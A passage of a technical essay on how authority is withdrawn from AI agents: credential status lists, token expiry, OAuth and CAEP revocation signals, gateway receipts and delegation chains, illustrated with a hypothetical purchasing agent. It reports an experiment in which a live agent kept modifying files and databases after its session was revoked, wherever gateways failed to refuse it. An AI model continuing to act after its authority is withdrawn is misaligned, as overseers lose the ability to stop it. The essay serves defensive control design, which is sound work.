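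The two standards also count the bits within each byte in opposite directions, Looker and colleagues from the right and Longley and colleagues from the left. In the example's first byte, 10111001, position 2 holds a 0 counted from the right and a 1 counted from the left. If a shop's software read a list that follows Looker and colleagues' standard from the left, it would refuse a valid credential at position 2 and accept a revoked one at position 5. Looker and colleagues warn programmers about misread positions and supply test data to catch them.

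Most credentials are valid at any one time, so the row is mostly zeros and compresses well. For a million credentials of which 1% are revoked, Looker and colleagues calculate a compressed size of 13.7 kB. A compressed list of identifiers for the revoked ones, their approximation of a CRL, takes about 158 kB. Neither figure includes signatures or other overhead. The saving is modest at that rate, but with half of the million revoked, the sizes are 122 kB and 7.6 MB. The difference could matter for agents if firms retire thousands of them whenever they change a model.

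Much of the demand for these lists comes from digital identity documents. According to the IETF record for the draft, it has at least six implementations, and the European Union's digital identity wallet project refers to it and is waiting for its publication. Agents could use the same lists without much change, because a list contains positions and bits whatever the credentials are for. However, Looker and colleagues deliberately left out any rules about whom to trust. A shop can verify that a certain issuer signed the list, but it needs another source to find out whether that issuer is entitled to vouch for agents.

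### Asking the issuer each time

A shop that asks the issuer at every payment doesn't have to rely on an old copy of the status list. Browsers checked web certificates this way with the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). When a browser received a website's certificate, it asked the certificate authority whether the certificate had been revoked and waited for the answer.

Mozilla found that an OCSP request delayed a connection by a median of 100 milliseconds. The wait was short, but it came at the start of the connection, when the user was watching an empty page. As CRLite took over up to 80% of Firefox's checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond delay would barely affect a purchasing agent that pays every ten seconds.

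Many services that agents use rely on OAuth, the usual standard for giving a program access to an account on another service without sharing the password. The firm's connection to its second bank could work this way. The bank's authorisation server issues a token, which the agent presents to the service that makes transfers. Through token introspection, the transfer service checks with the authorisation server that the token is still active. If the firm has revoked it, the next transfer fails.

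Introspection suits a single bank that runs both servers. It becomes harder with more organisations because, as Looker and colleagues point out, whoever checks the tokens has to contact each token's issuer. The issuer must also answer a query for every payment. If ten million agents each paid six times a minute, that would be a million queries a second, and every shop would depend on the issuer being available.

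OAuth also has a standard for withdrawing tokens, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (2013). The program that holds a token tells the authorisation server to cancel it. According to the standard's announcement, the IETF's *RFC 7009 on OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, this invalidates the token and, "if applicable", other tokens based on the same grant of permission. So if the purchasing agent had obtained several tokens from one approval by the firm, a single request might cancel them all.

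The guarantee covers the authorisation server's own records. A service that uses introspection will detect the cancellation at its next request, but one that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will accept the cancelled token until it expires.

In *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation List*, Pujol (2018) proposed that authorisation servers publish a list of the access tokens they had revoked, so that other services could check tokens locally. It was a single-author draft, due to expire in March 2019. Looker and colleagues now give OAuth access tokens as an example of what their status list could cover, which would let a service check many tokens with one download.

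### Letting credentials run out

An issuer can avoid both status lists and online checks by issuing credentials that expire quickly. It might give the purchasing agent a credential that lasts five minutes and renew it for as long as the firm wants the agent to work. The issuer withdraws the agent's authority by no longer renewing the credential. A shop needs only an accurate clock to check the expiry date, even when it has no connection to the issuer.

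The lifetime then determines how quickly a withdrawal takes effect, and vendors don't always make it short. Keycard, a company that issues credentials to agents, explains in its documentation page *Revoke once, access stops* that revocation prevents an agent from getting or renewing a credential, but a token the agent already holds works until it expires, which by default takes 24 hours. The customer can set a shorter lifetime for each service. Where a server asks Keycard for a credential on every call, access ends at the next call.

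Some credentials only pass through Keycard. A token issued by Google or GitHub keeps the lifetime that company gave it, and the customer must also cancel it there. A fixed password or key that Keycard stores for the agent has no expiry date, so the customer has to replace it. Keycard records both the withdrawal and the agent's next refused request, so the customer can later show when it acted and that the refusal followed.

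Short lifetimes suit quick jobs, such as buying an inner tube, but work badly for an agent that spends three days collecting quotes from suppliers. With five-minute credentials, that task needs 864 renewals. Looker and colleagues note that frequent reissue puts an extra burden on the issuer's systems. The task can also fail at any renewal. If the issuer is down for ten minutes, the agent may stop after ordering the frames but before ordering the wheels.

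The agent also needs a way to prove that it is entitled to the next credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, notes that a long task may continue after its first access token expires, so the agent needs a secure way to renew it. In OAuth, the agent usually keeps a second, longer-lasting token for this purpose. A thief who copies the second token can also renew access until the issuer discovers the theft and refuses.

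The issuer could ask a person to approve each renewal, but then the agent would have to wait whenever the mechanic was asleep. If the issuer asked him often enough, he would probably approve without reading. South describes this kind of consent fatigue as a security problem in its own right. Operators have an incentive to choose longer credential lifetimes, because a task that stops halfway annoys them immediately, while a long exposure window does them no harm until something goes wrong.

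### What a delay costs

The worst-case exposure window is the sum of three delays:

*exposure window = detection time + publication delay + longest time a relying party may rely on old information*

Detection time runs from the event that should end the agent's authority until somebody who can revoke the credential knows about it. Publication delay is the time the issuer then needs to act and publish the new status. The last term depends on the method. With a list, it is the longest time a shop may use a saved copy. With an expiring credential that nobody checks against a list, it is the time left before expiry. With an online check at every payment, it is close to zero, though a payment already under way may still go through.

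Suppose the bicycle firm's agent goes wrong and makes six $50 payments a minute, $300 in total. Suppose also that the firm notices at once and the issuer publishes the revocation immediately, so only the last term counts.

| What the shop relies on | Further payments, at worst | Loss, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| A status list refreshed every five minutes | 30 | $1,500 |
| A one-hour token, with no other check | 360 | $18,000 |
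| A 24-hour token, with no other check | 8,640 | $432,000 |
| A credential that allows only ten payments | 10 | $500 |

These are hypothetical maximums. The firm's card limit or bank balance would probably stop the agent long before it spent $432,000, and the firm might recover some of the money. But the comparison shows how much a default setting can matter. A 24-hour lifetime is normal for a program that reads a calendar, but a payment agent can do a great deal of damage in that time.

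The other two terms can easily be larger. At $300 a minute, the twelve days or so that the Salesloft Drift thieves had before revocation would cost almost $5.2 million, and a five-minute status list would not have reduced that cost. Faster publication is worth paying for only if someone is likely to notice the fault soon.

The publication delay and the life of a saved copy can add up. In Looker and colleagues' example list, the interval for fetching a fresh copy is 43,200 seconds, or 12 hours. If the issuer also publishes only every 12 hours, a revocation might not appear in a list for almost 12 hours. A shop that downloaded the previous list just before the new one appeared could then use it for another 12 hours, making the total delay almost 24 hours. At $300 a minute, that is again almost $432,000. A shop can avoid most of the second delay by counting the 12 hours from when the issuer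 signed the list, so that it checks for a new list when one is due. Looker and colleagues recommend counting from the download in ordinary cases, which spreads the load on the server, and counting from the signing for critical uses.

The ten-payment limit in the table is South's proposal. The paper describes revoking authority that agents pass to one another as a largely unsolved problem, and argues that time-based expiry works poorly for fast agents because they can do so much before the time runs out. It suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, so that the damage has a known bound even if revocation comes late. At six payments a minute, the purchasing agent would use up its ten in 100 seconds and have to ask for more.

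The credential needs a cap on the amount as well as the number of payments. The $500 in the table assumes that each of the ten payments is $50. Ten payments of $5,000 would total $50,000.

Somebody also has to count the payments. A card bank can do this easily for its own token, because every online payment made with the token passes through the bank. If the agent shows a signed file to dozens of shops, however, each shop sees only its own sales, and the agent could make ten payments at every one of them. To prevent this, the shops would have to report each payment to a common counter before accepting it, which turns the count limit into another online check. Where a single organisation already sees all the payments, the limit adds little work and is effective even when nobody has noticed the fault. It is less suitable for an agent that carries out thousands of small operations, because the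 agent would constantly need new credentials.

### When no answer comes

A shop will eventually try to check an agent's credential and get no answer. It can then accept the agent anyway (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). Card issuers face the same choice when a network stands in for a bank that is offline. They can settle it in advance because the network's rules bind everyone involved, but a shop dealing with an unfamiliar agent has to decide for itself.

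Mozilla wanted Firefox to fail closed "to the greatest extent possible", according to its *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*. It also wanted checks that added no delay, needed little storage and revealed no more than necessary. For a long time, no method met all these aims.

The conflict became visible when Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority by number of certificates, gave up OCSP. In *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, Ristić (2025) reported that Let's Encrypt planned to stop in early May 2025, which created a problem for browsers that still depended on OCSP. A commenter on Mozilla's *Bug 1429800 (crlite)*, the public record of work on the new system, reported that Firefox was accepting revoked certificates because Let's Encrypt no longer provided OCSP for new ones. This is only one comment, but it fits what Ristić had expected of browsers that were slow to replace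 OCSP.

Failing closed would have been worse for most users. Firefox would have refused legitimate websites because it could not check their certificates, and people would have blamed the browser or switched to another. But failing open gives weak protection against a deliberate attack. Someone who impersonates a website often controls part of the user's connection, for instance through a café's wireless network, and can block the OCSP request so that the browser accepts the certificate without checking whether it has been revoked.

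Shops that deal with agents are somewhat better protected, because a thief who has copied the purchasing agent's credential usually doesn't control the connection between the shop and the issuer. To exploit a shop that fails open, the thief would have to wait for an outage or cause one by flooding the status service with requests. Either is harder than blocking a request on a network the thief already controls.

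Failing closed is also risky, because one broken status service would stop every agent whose credentials depend on it, at every shop. The more shops rely on the same service, the more attractive it is to attackers who want to disrupt trade. Looker and colleagues nevertheless recommend that a relying party reject a credential if it cannot complete the status check. This is probably the right default for payments, since a delayed order of bicycle parts does less harm than an unlimited number of fraudulent ones, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that orders medicine for a hospital.

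A shop with a saved list has to make the choice less often. If the issuer's server goes down for an hour, a shop with a 12-hour copy won't notice. Because the list is signed, any third party can host a copy, and Longley and colleagues allow the agent to bring a recent one. The shop can verify that the issuer signed the copy, and can still insist on a newer one if it is too old.

Two settings determine how long a shop may use a saved list. One sets when the shop should look for a fresh copy, and the other sets an expiry date after which it must not rely on the list. Between these times, a shop that cannot reach the server may keep using the old copy. In the example from Looker and colleagues, the first limit is 12 hours and the second is 7,000 days, or about 19 years. They did not mean these values as advice, and they say that reasonable ones depend on the use. But if an issuer copied them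 and its server disappeared, shops could keep relying on the same old list for years, which would increase the last term of the exposure window.

A shop could also decide by order size, accepting a $20 order when it can't complete the check but refusing a $2,000 one. The old floor limits for cards worked similarly and had the same weakness, which is that many small purchases can add up to a large loss. An agent can place a hundred $20 orders much faster than a card thief could walk into a hundred shops, so the limit would have to apply to the total spent during the outage.

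### What a status check reveals

An issuer that answers every status check also learns who is checking. With OCSP, a browser's request revealed to the certificate authority which website the user was about to visit. Browsers typically sent the request unencrypted, so anyone watching the connection could see it too. Mozilla gave this as the main reason certificate authorities were moving away from OCSP, and it planned to switch off OCSP for most ordinary certificates in Firefox 142. Longley and colleagues give the example of somebody proving their age at a bar with a digital driving licence. If the bar checks the licence individually, the licensing office can find out who went drinking, where and when.

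In the purchasing agent's case, the issuer could see which suppliers the bicycle firm uses and how often it buys from them. A card-issuing bank already knows much of this about its customers. This visibility would be more awkward if the issuer were a marketplace that competed with those suppliers.

A status list hides which credential is being checked among many others. When a shop downloads a list that covers 131,072 credentials, the minimum size that Longley and colleagues require, the issuer learns that the shop downloaded the list but not which agent the shop was checking. If a third party hosts the list, even the shop's identity can be hidden from the issuer. This protection depends on how many credentials are in use. If the issuer has granted only three, the other 131,069 entries are unused, and the issuer can guess fairly well which agent the shop was checking.

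A dishonest issuer can also defeat the arrangement by giving each credential its own list, or its own web address for a shared list, and watching which address a shop opens. Looker and colleagues suggest that a shop with many customers could detect this by comparing the number of lists it fetches with the number of credentials it sees. A small shop would be unlikely to notice.

A public list also gives information to outsiders. A competitor could download it regularly to estimate how many credentials an issuer has granted and how often it revokes them. Issuers can make these estimates less reliable by assigning positions at random and adding decoy entries. Looker and colleagues also warn that a suspension reveals more than a simple valid or invalid status, and advise issuers to consider revoking and reissuing the credential instead. That would mean more work for a firm that freezes its agent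 for an afternoon to look into some odd wheelset orders, but it would reveal less to outsiders.

The rules were written to protect people's privacy, and some of them work against a shared kill switch. A list address and a position together identify one credential, so two shops that compared them could tell that they had dealt with the same agent. To prevent this, Looker and colleagues recommend that issuers hand out batches of credentials that the holder uses once each. This protects somebody who shows a driving licence in several bars. But if the purchasing agent used a new credential at every shop, a shop that caught it cheating could not usefully warn the next one. Only the issuer would know which credentials belonged together, and it would have to revoke the whole batch.

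Old status information raises a similar conflict. If the firm disputes a payment made at 14:05, it matters whether the issuer had revoked the credential by then. Looker and colleagues include an option to request the list as it stood at an earlier time, but recommend against it without strong reasons because it makes people easier to track. Payment disputes seem a strong enough reason, at least for an agent that works for a company.

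A shop can also save the address and position and check the status again later. Looker and colleagues treat this as a possible abuse, for example by someone monitoring whether an employer has suspended an employee, but they accept that banks may need to check their customers regularly. The marketplace would also have good reason to recheck if it checked the purchasing agent's credential once, when the firm opened the account, and then let the agent log in with a key for months. Unless it checked again or somebody told it, it would not learn that the issuer had since revoked the credential.

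## Sending a revocation to other organisations and confirming that it worked

An issuer that wants to tell a marketplace about a revocation needs a message format, somewhere to send the message, and a way to find out whether the marketplace acted on it. The OpenID Foundation has finished standards for the format and delivery. Methods for confirming that the marketplace acted are much less developed, and a sender can easily mistake an acknowledgement for proof that the agent has stopped.

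### One "session revoked" message

The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) describes how one organisation, the transmitter, sends signed reports of security events to another, the receiver. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines several of these events, including "session revoked", which means that someone has ended a user's login session. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "human or robotic users", so a message can concern an agent that has its own account.

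So far, the bicycle firm's purchasing agent has used a key to enter the marketplace. Suppose it instead logs in through an account with the firm's identity provider, a service that confirms to other services who is logging in, and the marketplace relies on that confirmation. A revocation would then reach the marketplace as follows.

1. Before anything goes wrong, the marketplace opens an event stream with the identity provider. It proves who it is, asks for "session revoked" events and gives a web address for them. The provider replies with the event types it will actually send, which may be fewer than the marketplace requested.
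2. The agent starts ordering forty wheelsets a day, and the firm ends its session at the identity provider.
3. The provider writes a message about this, signs it and sends it to the marketplace's address.
4. The marketplace checks the signature against the provider's published key. It also checks that the message comes from the provider it opened the stream with. It then acknowledges receipt.
5. The marketplace looks for a matching session and decides what to do about it.

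The message might contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Sender | The firm's identity provider |
| Intended receiver | The marketplace |
| Subject | The agent's account number at the provider, and its session |
| Event | Session revoked |
| Time of the revocation | 14:05:00 |
| Time of the message | 14:05:03 |
| Reason, for administrators | Unusual number of orders |

The gap between the two times is how long the provider took to pass on the news. In one of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's examples the gap is 168 seconds, long enough for sixteen payments by an agent that pays every ten seconds. Those values are illustrative, but a firm in a dispute over late orders would want the real ones.

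With push delivery, the provider sends the message straight to the marketplace. With polling, the provider holds the message until the marketplace asks for new events, so a marketplace that polls every ten minutes may learn of a revocation up to ten minutes late. Polling is the default if the marketplace doesn't choose a method.

CAEP also has a "risk level change" event, which lets a sender report that a user or session has become a low, medium or high risk, and give a reason. A bank that has blocked a suspicious agent could use this event to warn other organisations without claiming any right to revoke the agent's other credentials, which the bank did not issue.

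### What has to be in place beforehand

None of this works between organisations that have not already set up a connection. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) requires the receiver to create a stream before the transmitter can send it anything, and the transmitter can refuse. If 1,000 shops each wanted to hear from 50 identity providers, they would need 50,000 streams. A large marketplace could manage its share of these, but a small shop that sells one inner tube to an unfamiliar agent probably would not bother to set one up.

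A stream can also stop working without anybody noticing. Revocations may be rare, so if a receiver gets no messages for a month, there may have been none to send or the connection may have failed. The receiver can request a test message, although a successful test shows only that delivery works. If the transmitter pauses a stream, for instance because the receiver has been inactive, it should keep the messages for later but may drop some. It keeps no messages if it disables the stream.

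The two organisations also need a shared name for the agent. An SSF message can identify its subject by an email address, an account number at a named provider, a session or a particular token, among other things. The identity provider can name the account it created, but the second bank may not recognise that name because it knows the agent only by an access token. The organisations can agree on their own format, but the framework does not specify how.

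A name that is too broad can cut off more than the agent. If the agent works under the mechanic's account and the message gives only his email address, the marketplace may log him out too. The sender can narrow the subject by also specifying a session or an application. The framework has standard fields for both, but none for an agent.

A revocation works only if the receiver is willing to act on it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide how to handle events, from treating them as background information to enforcing them without exception. A marketplace can therefore acknowledge a "session revoked" message, keep taking the agent's orders and still comply with the standard. This discretion is a serious weakness in a kill switch, but it also stops one company's mistaken or self-interested block from spreading automatically.

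### A command to revoke every token

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a stronger measure than a CAEP event for services that use OAuth. An outside party, such as an identity provider or a security team's software, sends the service's authorisation server a request that names a user. The server must then cancel all the user's refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens, and make the user log in again before it issues more. It should also cancel the access tokens already in use, if it can. Parecki describes this request as a command with defined results, unlike a CAEP event, which he describes as a signal that the receiver may ignore.

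In ordinary OAuth token revocation, a program sends back a token it holds to revoke it. Parecki's request needs only the user's identity, so the bicycle firm could use it even if it had lost track of which tokens its agent had collected. The firm would still have to send a request to each service, and each service would have to accept requests from the firm's identity provider.

The command cancels all of one user's tokens and sessions at that service. This is what the firm wants if the agent has its own account, but it is disruptive if the agent shares the mechanic's. Anyone who steals the sender's credentials could also use the command to log people out on all their devices. Parecki recommends that a server let each identity provider revoke tokens only for its own users.

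A success reply means only that the server has started processing the request. The server may send this reply without cancelling the access tokens, since some services never check them with the server. The February 2026 version of the proposal adds an optional completion notice, a CAEP "session revoked" event that the server sends to the caller once it has revoked all the user's tokens and enforced the new login.

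The Parecki draft has no formal standing at the IETF. It was an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and its status page listed it as expired at the end of August 2026.

### Profiles for companies and for agents

SSF and CAEP leave a lot optional, so two products can follow both and still be unable to work together. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets minimum requirements. Receivers must accept subjects named by email address or by an account number at a named provider, and a "session revoked" message must include a reason for administrators. But a product has to support only one of three uses: session revocation, credential changes, and changes in whether a device meets security rules. An identity provider that reports only on devices and a marketplace that handles only revoked sessions would both conform, but no revocation would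 pass between them.

The profile was still a draft in September 2026. The OpenID Foundation announced in *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) that changes to the text required new dates for review and voting.

Another of the foundation's groups, the OpenID IPSIE (Interoperability Profile for Secure Identity in the Enterprise) Working Group, is working on a wider set of rules for business software. It plans to narrow the options in existing standards for login, account management, risk signals, logout and token revocation. *IPSIE SL1 OpenID Connect Profile 1.0 Draft 00* (Parecki, 2025) is a draft of the login rules for the first level. A contributor to the group's online discussion noted that this level has no provision for a logout started by the identity provider or the application (deansaxe, 2025). The higher levels do, so a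 company that wants a kill switch from IPSIE would need one of those. The group was still holding regular meetings in September 2026.

Neither the CAEP profile nor IPSIE's list of topics includes anything specific to agents. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites several drafts from 2026 that include agent-specific measures. For example, the Agent Identity Protocol combines signed notices with repeated delivery attempts and a status check as a fallback, while the Delegation Receipt Protocol relies on a signed log of revocations. These are individual proposals too, and a relying party has little reason to build for one until others do.

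Okta, which says it founded the IPSIE group, sells a product that it claims can end compromised sessions across applications in seconds. Okta acknowledges that agents crossing between organisations remain an open problem for the industry. Its current method for agents assumes that one identity provider serves many applications. This method would help the bicycle firm with business software that its staff reach through a single login, but not with the second bank or the wallet.

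### Six stages from decision to effect

Even if the marketplace accepts the message and intends to obey it, the agent may carry on. A large service rarely makes all its decisions in one place. It may have many gateways, which allow or refuse each call an agent makes to a tool, such as a request to place an order. Each gateway may keep its own copy of the agent's permissions for speed, so the system that receives the revocation then has to update every copy.

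Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The issuer |
| C1 | The transmitter has queued a signed message | The transmitter |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | The delivery system |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it | The receiver |
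| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and issued a receipt | The gateways |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period | A separate check of the files, payments or other results |

They count a revocation as complete only when

*C0 holds, and C4 and C5 hold for every listed gateway*

This condition does not include C1 to C3. They help the sender find where a message got stuck, but Liu and colleagues prove that they cannot establish completion, however carefully the sender collects the evidence.

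The proof compares two cases. In both, the issuer records the revocation, the message goes out, and the receiver acknowledges and stores it. In the first case, every gateway then gets the update and refuses the agent. In the second, one gateway misses the update and lets a call through. The evidence up to C3 is the same in both cases, so anyone who sees only that evidence must give the same answer in both. Answering "complete" would be wrong in the second case, and answering "not complete" would fail to confirm a revocation that worked in the first.

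To tell the cases apart, the sender needs evidence from the gateways and the results of the calls. Without that evidence, it needs a stronger assumption, such as that updates always arrive within a known time or that gateways fail closed when they lose contact with the receiver.

Software often reports success before a revocation is complete. In Parecki's proposal, the success reply means only that revocation has begun. Even the completion notice covers just tokens and logins at the authorisation server, and does not include receipts from separate gateways or a check on what the agent did afterwards.

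Liu and colleagues built a program that applies their definition and compared it with two simpler rules on eight test cases. The revocation was complete in only one of them. The rule that accepted storage by the receiver (C3) as completion wrongly confirmed seven cases. The rule that waited for all the gateway receipts (C4) wrongly confirmed five, because calls had already gone through, evidence of effects was missing or the observation period was still open. The new program made no mistakes. Because they had built the cases around these faults, the result shows how each rule fails, but not how often it would fail in practice.

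### Cutting one receiver off from its gateways

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues rented 16 computers from Amazon's cloud service. Eight were gateways. The other eight ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server) and its database, two receivers, a file service, a second database that the agent's calls changed, a program that made the calls, and a controller that introduced the fault.

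Receiver A passed revocations to four gateways and receiver B to the other four. In each trial, the program ended a real Keycloak session and then replayed 225 calls through the gateways. Any call that got through would create a file or a database row, so the team could count these calls without relying on the gateways' own reports.

The fault was a network rule that stopped receiver B from contacting its four gateways. Everything else kept working, including the links from Keycloak to receiver B and from the gateways to the files. So if calls got through, the cause would be that the gateways had missed the revocation, not a general breakdown.

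The team ran 30 blocks, each with a normal phase, a phase with the fault and a recovery phase after they removed it. They then repeated all 30 on another 16 computers and got identical totals.

| Phase | Calls in each execution | Calls that took effect | Receiver B's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 6,750 | 0 | Message stored, four gateway receipts |
| Receiver B cut off | 6,750 | 3,360 | Message stored, no gateway receipts |
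| Recovery | 6,750 | 0 | Message stored, four gateway receipts |

In every block with the fault, 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) took effect, although both receivers had acknowledged and stored the message. Keycloak correctly recorded the message as delivered, so an administrator who looked only at that record would have seen no difference between the normal phase and the fault.

The 49.78% results from how the team divided the calls among gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail. The team had assigned 112 of the calls to receiver B's gateways beforehand, so cutting off those gateways was bound to let 112 through. If receiver B had served only one gateway, the same fault would have let through about 28, or 12%. Repeating the trial 60 times shows that the set-up behaves consistently, but does not show how often such a fault happens in real services.

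The experiment does show that the gap in the proof can occur with real identity software, network connections and file changes. The team had written the receivers and gateways themselves, so they also ran a test, on one computer, with two independently maintained policy engines, which are programs that decide whether to allow a request. They cut off the engine that controlled the files, and all 112 file calls took effect.

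### A live agent after revocation

Replayed calls do not change when a gateway refuses them, but an agent can try again, choose another tool or give up. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on ten tasks involving files and databases from a public benchmark. The agent attempted each task twice under each of three conditions: no revocation, normal revocation, and revocation with the gateways cut off. The team let the agent's first tool call finish, then ended the session before the agent saw the result.

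| After the session ended | Normal delivery | Gateways cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made more calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent soon stopped trying when the gateways refused it and continued its task when they let it through, so the figures do not show that the fault made it eleven times as active. Many of the 344 calls changed nothing, presumably because the agent was only reading. In four of the 20 runs with the fault, it made no changes after the revocation.

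The sample is small, and the agent completed only four tasks by the benchmark's criteria across all 60 runs. A more capable agent might have done more with the access it kept, or looked harder for another way in after a refusal. But the test shows that a real agent can keep changing files and records for as long as a gateway lets it.

### Confirmation between separate companies

One team controlled every machine in these experiments, so it could list all the gateways, read their receipts and count the files. No organisation can do all of this for the bicycle firm's agent.

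Confirmation would start with a list of the systems that accept the agent's credential. Companies may not want to show outsiders how their internal systems are connected, so a marketplace might sign one receipt on behalf of all its gateways. This is more realistic, but the issuer would have to trust that the marketplace had heard back from every gateway before signing. A marketplace that signed as soon as its receiver had stored the message would repeat the mistake in the experiment.

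Each receipt would need to identify the revocation, the gateway or company that applied it, and the time it began refusing the agent's calls. The parties would also have to agree on which kinds of call to watch, and for how long. If a marketplace checked for only an hour and reported no orders after 14:06, it could miss an order the agent placed the next day.

Evidence about a revocation's effects should come from somewhere other than the gateway that was supposed to refuse the call. The firm already has some of this evidence for purchases. If the marketplace's receipt gives 14:06 as the time of revocation and the card bank records a new purchase there at 14:20, the revocation has failed. Liu and colleagues' program keeps such a violation on record even if a late receipt arrives. It would be harder to check whether the agent had read the firm's customer list after the revocation, because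 only the service that held the list might have a record of it.

Somebody also has to act when a receipt is missing. Polling for the message again may not help, because once the receiver acknowledges a pushed message, the transmitter treats it as delivered and no longer has it to send. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping the message pending until the gateways have confirmed it, or giving receivers a separate record of revocations to consult.

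They also compared ten ways of spreading a revocation in a computer model with 1,000 gateways. One method sent messages directly, then repaired gaps through other gateways and a shared log. With 20% of the direct paths blocked, this repair method let through an average of 0.9 forbidden calls per gateway, compared with about 51 for polling a signed log every ten seconds. The repair method used eight messages per gateway and polling used six, whereas asking a central service before every call used 600. With half of the direct paths blocked, the repair method still let through fewer than two forbidden calls per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages, more than the limit of 8.1 they had set in advance. The models simplify each method, so the differences between methods are a better guide than the exact numbers.

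Until the receipts arrive, the firm has to decide what the agent may do. It could stop the whole task, pause new calls or require an online check for each one. Pausing seems sensible for buying bicycle parts, but it does not help if the firm has lost control of the agent or a thief has copied its credentials. The firm then depends on the companies receiving the calls to refuse them.

Even a full set of receipts covers only the gateways on the list. If the agent has opened an account at a shop the firm doesn't know about, or given a sub-agent a credential of its own, nobody will ask that shop or the gateways the sub-agent uses for a receipt.

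## Which agents lose authority when one delegation is withdrawn

An agent that hands part of a job to another agent usually has to hand over some of its authority too. This delegation can continue for several steps. The bicycle firm's purchasing agent might ask a pricing agent to collect quotes, and the pricing agent might ask a freight company's agent to book a sample shipment. The firm's authority has then passed through three agents in two organisations. If somebody withdraws a grant in the middle of this chain, the marketplace that takes the orders needs to know which other agents should stop.

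### Tokens that the holder can narrow

An agent should never pass on more authority than it has. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, allows an agent to derive a child token from a parent token only if

*a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d*

The letters stand for the action, the resource, the number of calls allowed, the expiry time, and how many more times an agent may pass the authority on. A prime (′) marks the child's value. If the purchasing agent may make 100 calls to the marketplace by Friday, it can give the pricing agent 20 calls by Wednesday, but not 200 calls or an extra week. The number of further delegations allowed must fall at every step, which limits the length of the chain. These conditions compare each child only with its parent, so without a shared count of calls across sub-agents, the purchasing agent could give 100 calls to each of ten sub-agents.

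*AIP* (2026) points out that in ordinary OAuth, only the authorisation server can narrow a token. The purchasing agent therefore has to request a weaker token from the server each time it delegates. This lets the server track each delegation, but adds a network request.

Two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder restrict a token without contacting the issuer. In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), an orchestrator agent restricts its Macaroon to a company's "Projects" data and gives the result to a manager agent. The manager restricts it further to read-only access and gives that version to a database agent. Cryptography protects each restriction, so later holders can add restrictions but not remove them.

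Macaroons suit a single organisation better than an open market. Anyone who checks a Macaroon needs the secret used to create it, so a marketplace that could check the firm's Macaroons could also forge them (Asor, 2026, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*). Biscuits avoid this by using public keys. Asor's proposal, an individual IETF draft from September 2026, brings the same idea to OAuth tokens. The agent presents the whole chain, and the shop checks it.

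1. It verifies the signature on every token and makes sure that it trusts the issuer of the first.
2. It computes a fingerprint of each parent token and compares this with the fingerprint stored in the child, so nobody can attach a child to a more generous parent.
3. It confirms that no child has more authority than its parent or expires later.
4. It makes the agent prove that it holds the secret key for the last token.
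5. It looks up the tokens in a saved status list.
6. It checks that the last token permits this particular order.

### Why a withdrawal may not reach the last holder

When agents narrow tokens offline, the issuer doesn't know which tokens exist. If the firm withdraws the purchasing agent's authority, the freight agent's token still has valid signatures and a future expiry date. There is no clear, immediate way to carry the withdrawal down the chain, a problem South calls largely unsolved.

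The problem is easier to manage if the last token carries its whole history. The Biscuit code library on docs.rs gives each block of a token its own revocation identifier, where a block is either the original grant or a later restriction. The freight agent's Biscuit token would still contain the firm's original block. Once the firm published that block's identifier as revoked, a marketplace that checked every block would refuse the freight agent, even if the firm had never heard of the agent. Asor's status-list check works in much the same way.

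Both designs depend on the marketplace checking the whole chain against a recent list. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes short-lived tokens and a second method, in which the service follows each token's reference back to its parent. This lets an issuer cut off any branch, but the check takes longer as the chain grows.

The issuer also has to revoke the right token. Narrowing a token creates a new one and leaves the original valid, so if the firm revokes only the pricing agent's token, the purchasing agent can issue it another from its own.

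In theory, workable methods exist for a single chain of delegations. It is harder to decide what should happen when an agent has received the same authority from two sources and one of them withdraws it.

### The VERA rule

Suppose the bicycle firm shares a trade account at the marketplace with a bike-hire company, and either of them can authorise orders. The firm authorises its purchasing agent, and the hire company authorises its fleet agent. Both agents pass the permission to an ordering agent, which a software company runs for the two businesses. The ordering agent passes it to a delivery agent that can change orders. This gives two paths:

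- bicycle firm → purchasing agent → ordering agent → delivery agent
- hire company → fleet agent → ordering agent → delivery agent

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) models such arrangements as a graph. Each agent is a node, and each delegation is an arrow from the giver to the receiver. The organisation that runs the giver signs the delegation. The roots of the graph are the parties whose authority the marketplace already accepts, in this case the two businesses. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root.

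The agents that should stop when somebody withdraws a grant *e* are

*reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})*

Here *G* is the graph, *reach(G)* is everyone reachable from a root, and the backslash means "without". The marketplace lists everyone who had authority, removes the withdrawn grant, and makes the list again. Anyone on the first list but not the second should stop.

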